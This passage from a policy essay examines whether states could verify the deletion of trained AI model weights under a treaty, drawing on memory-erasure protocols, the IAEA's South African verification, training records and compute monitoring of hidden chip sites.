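The Iranian case fits this pattern only in part. The 2025 campaign hit the nuclear sites, and the war of 2026 went far beyond them. But Wormuth said nuclear sites were no longer a main target because the earlier strikes had largely worked. The wider war is therefore poor evidence that failed denial leads to punishment, and better evidence that a successful attack may not end the conflict. By August 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, the IAEA's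 estimates still implied that Iran had enough material for up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

Threats of punishment are also harder to believe. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and the United States might dismiss another. Carrying out the threat after the rival had finished its model would not bring the model back under anyone's control, and the attacker would invite terrible retaliation just to keep its word.

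Threatening punishment could reduce the pressure to attack early in one respect. A threat against ports and power stations still works after a rival backs up its model weights, so a state can wait for better evidence if it expects to be able to carry out the threat later. But if it thinks a superintelligence would soon protect its rival from nuclear retaliation as well, the window for punishment is also closing, and the state again faces pressure to attack early.

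## Whether a state could prove that every copy has been deleted

A threat or a treaty might persuade a state to give up a trained model without an attack. Inspectors would then have to verify that the devices the state presents no longer hold the weights, and that it has not kept a copy on a device it withheld. Engineers can come close to proving that a device is blank, but nobody has a method for proving that no other copy exists.

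The gap between deleting every copy and proving it weakens threats in particular. A state that deletes every copy loses its model and may still be attacked if its rival suspects that one remains. A state that foresees this has less reason to comply.

### Proving that a device is blank

To check that a two-terabyte drive has been erased, an inspector can send it two terabytes of random data and ask for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that returns all of it had no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure similarly, requiring that at some point in the exchange the device's entire writable memory match what the inspector sent. At ten gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 27 minutes if the drive can write that fast.

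*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces how researchers have refined the idea. In Perito and Tsudik's 2010 version, the device sends back only a short code, which it computes from the random data using the last bits to arrive as a key. It cannot start computing until it has the key, so it must first store everything else. In later designs, the inspector sends only a short random seed, which the device expands into a table that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for entries at random, allowing too little time to recompute them. A device that had kept the weights in half its memory would be missing half the table, so its chance of answering 20 requests correctly would be about one in a million.

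These methods would need work before anyone used them on model weights. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. Kimi K3's file is about 3.5 million times that size. The running time of one early design that uses a seed grows with the square of the memory. Another is faster but guarantees that only a thirty-second of the memory is erased. A newer protocol can guarantee 90% on a device with eight kilobytes, but 90% of a 20-terabyte drive would leave two terabytes without guaranteed erasure, enough room for Kimi K3.

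The inspector also has to know the true size of the memory, because a drive that secretly held four terabytes instead of two could pass with the weights intact. Researchers designed these protocols to clear malware from cheap devices, not to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering overwritten data. Shredding an ordinary drive would be simpler. Proofs of erasure are more useful for equipment the owner wants to keep, such as servers full of AI chips.

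### The other disk

Suppose a state has the weights on two disks, A and B, and hides B in a safe. The inspector overwrites A with random data, and A passes the erasure test. An engineer then copies the weights from B back to A. The test result would have been the same if B had never existed, so an inspector who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a second disk should still think so afterwards. The state's consent to the test is no reassurance either, because a state with a hidden copy loses nothing by agreeing.

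Disk B could even help disk A cheat by storing the random data and supplying the answers. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that the usual protocols are "trivially defeated" by such help, which is why most designers assumed that the device was cut off from the outside world. Their own protocols time each reply, so they work as long as the connection to any helper is fairly slow. The inspector can then trust the proof that disk A was erased, but still learns nothing about a disk B that is unplugged in another city.

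If the copies were encrypted, a state could destroy the key instead of deleting them, but the inspector would then have to establish that nobody had kept a copy of the key.

### What inspectors could check in South Africa

South Africa is the best precedent for a state that gave up a dangerous capability and then had to prove it. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh, according to NTI. He first revealed in March 1993 that they had existed. By then, IAEA inspectors were at work in the country because South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium.

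In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by an American national laboratory, former inspectors recall how they came to separate "correctness" from "completeness". A declaration is correct if the state has what it says it has, and complete if it has nothing else. Weighing the declared uranium could show only that the declaration was correct. To test whether it was complete, the inspectors worked out how much the enrichment plants must have produced:

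Uranium produced − uranium used or lost in waste = uranium that should remain

For example, if the plants had made 1,000 kilograms and 150 had gone into reactors and waste, 850 should remain. A state that presented only 800 would have to explain the missing 50.

The inspectors could do this calculation because the plants had kept 15 years of operating records, against their own rules. They recalculated the plants' output and had laboratories in several countries date samples of the records' paper and ink. They measured drums of waste to estimate how much uranium had been lost that way. After de Klerk's announcement, they matched numbered parts from each bomb against the weapons records. South African History Online reports that the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that it had verified the dismantlement.

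All this took unusual cooperation. The inspectors needed South Africa's help to get into closed plants and operating archives, according to the agency's own account, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). Demetrius Perricos, who co-wrote it, led the team.

Model weights are more like the weapons programme's records than its uranium, and the inspectors had much less success with the records. The government said it had already destroyed drawings and computer software, according to *South Africa* (2023), an item in a nonproliferation archive. The inspectors loaded the remaining weapons records onto trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. Perricos told PNNL that the South Africans said they had allowed no copies, but he admitted he could not be sure.

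### Records that might account for a model

The closest equivalent to the plants' operating records would be a record of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a short fingerprint of it. The developer would also hand over a full transcript of the run, including the data and settings, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training in a data center that both sides trusted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extra processors that issue "receipts" showing what data a chip processed and how, so inspectors could trace a finished model back through its training.

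With such records, inspectors could account for computing much as they account for uranium. They would take the total hours that the chips were available, subtract the hours used for declared work, and ask about the rest. This could expose a model that the state had trained in secret, but it would not reveal secret copies of a declared model, because copying a model does not change its training record. The records could also be dangerous, because a complete set of snapshots includes another copy of the weights, and anyone who has a transcript could use it to train the model again.

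Storage and transfer logs record copying directly. If inspectors had their own equipment on every data line out of the building from the first day of training, and searched everyone who left, they might be able to account for every copy. Few states would grant a rival that access before they had agreed to give anything up. Without it, inspectors would depend on the owner's logs, and the owner could delete the entry for one transfer. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa could check the paperwork against drums of waste, but copying a file uses up no raw material, produces no waste and leaves the original unchanged. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms because they are specialised and take up a lot of space.

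The remaining source of evidence is the staff. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but say the results would depend on how many accomplices there were and how loyal they were. If each person who knew a secret had a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery would be about 98% for a secret data center with 200 staff, but about 6% for a hidden drive that three people knew about.

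### What proposed agreements do about existing models

The most detailed draft treaty would not require anyone to delete a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of older models to a tenth of that, but states could keep running the models they already had. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new model, so the world's most capable models would probably be ones that predated the treaty.

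Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Developers have already released the weights of many large models, and stopping people from using them isn't feasible, while preventing large-scale retraining is. They also argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because after that governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive inspections. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since then.

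The draft treaty might even create more copies, because its technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, from the medium-sized training runs it monitors. A state that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but the draft does not mention the state's weights.

Other proposals have a similar focus. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight of them, including this draft, into categories that all concern chips, computing work or people. None of the categories involves searching for stored weights, partly because the paper covers only agreements that work by controlling hardware. The agreement used as a test case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) would cover new training runs. Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions includes how far AI models could spread before a halt became infeasible.

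### Watching the computers instead

A hidden file can't be used until someone loads it onto chips, which are much easier to find. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a coalition could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Inspectors there could rerun samples of the declared work. If an operator had secretly run a banned model in place of a permitted one, the new answers would probably not match the original ones.

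Electrical measurements might also help. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current supplied to a chip with recordings of its declared work and raises an alarm if they differ. It cannot distinguish hidden training from work unrelated to AI, but an alarm would show inspectors where to look. The method was reliable only when the recordings covered every kind of declared work.

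If all this worked, a state that feared an intelligence recursion could let its rival keep the file, because the rival could not run it on a large scale without being noticed.

Chips that inspectors do not know about make deletion hard to prove. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. The table combines their estimates of what outsiders could detect with the earlier assumption that a server with eight H200 chips runs 40 agents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and an H200 counts as roughly one.

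| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Chance of detection | AI agents it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low: it fits in a 12-metre container | About 480 |
| 1,000 | Low: its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner conceals it | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | High, though concealment might still succeed | 500,000 |

The draft treaty requires monitoring for clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. The eight-chip server that can hold a one-terabyte model falls below both limits, so it would not break the rules. Monitoring compute is therefore a poor substitute for deletion if the danger is a cyberweapon or help with designing a pathogen.

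It is a better substitute, though not a certain one, if the danger is a recursion. The 100,000 AI researchers in the earlier example needed 20,000 chips, which a determined state might be able to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only under demanding conditions, and that maintenance would be much easier in disused mines. These estimates are for single sites. A state could also spread the 20,000 chips over 200 containers, but more people would then have to keep the secret.

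A hidden copy would also hold its value better under a treaty than without one, because a halt would keep newer models from overtaking it. If the treaty collapsed, a state with a hidden copy could load it onto its remaining chips within hours, while a state that had deleted every copy would need months to train another model.

How much of this risk to accept is a political decision, as Daley shows with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty that covered large clusters of chips but left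 out stored weights would be a similar compromise.
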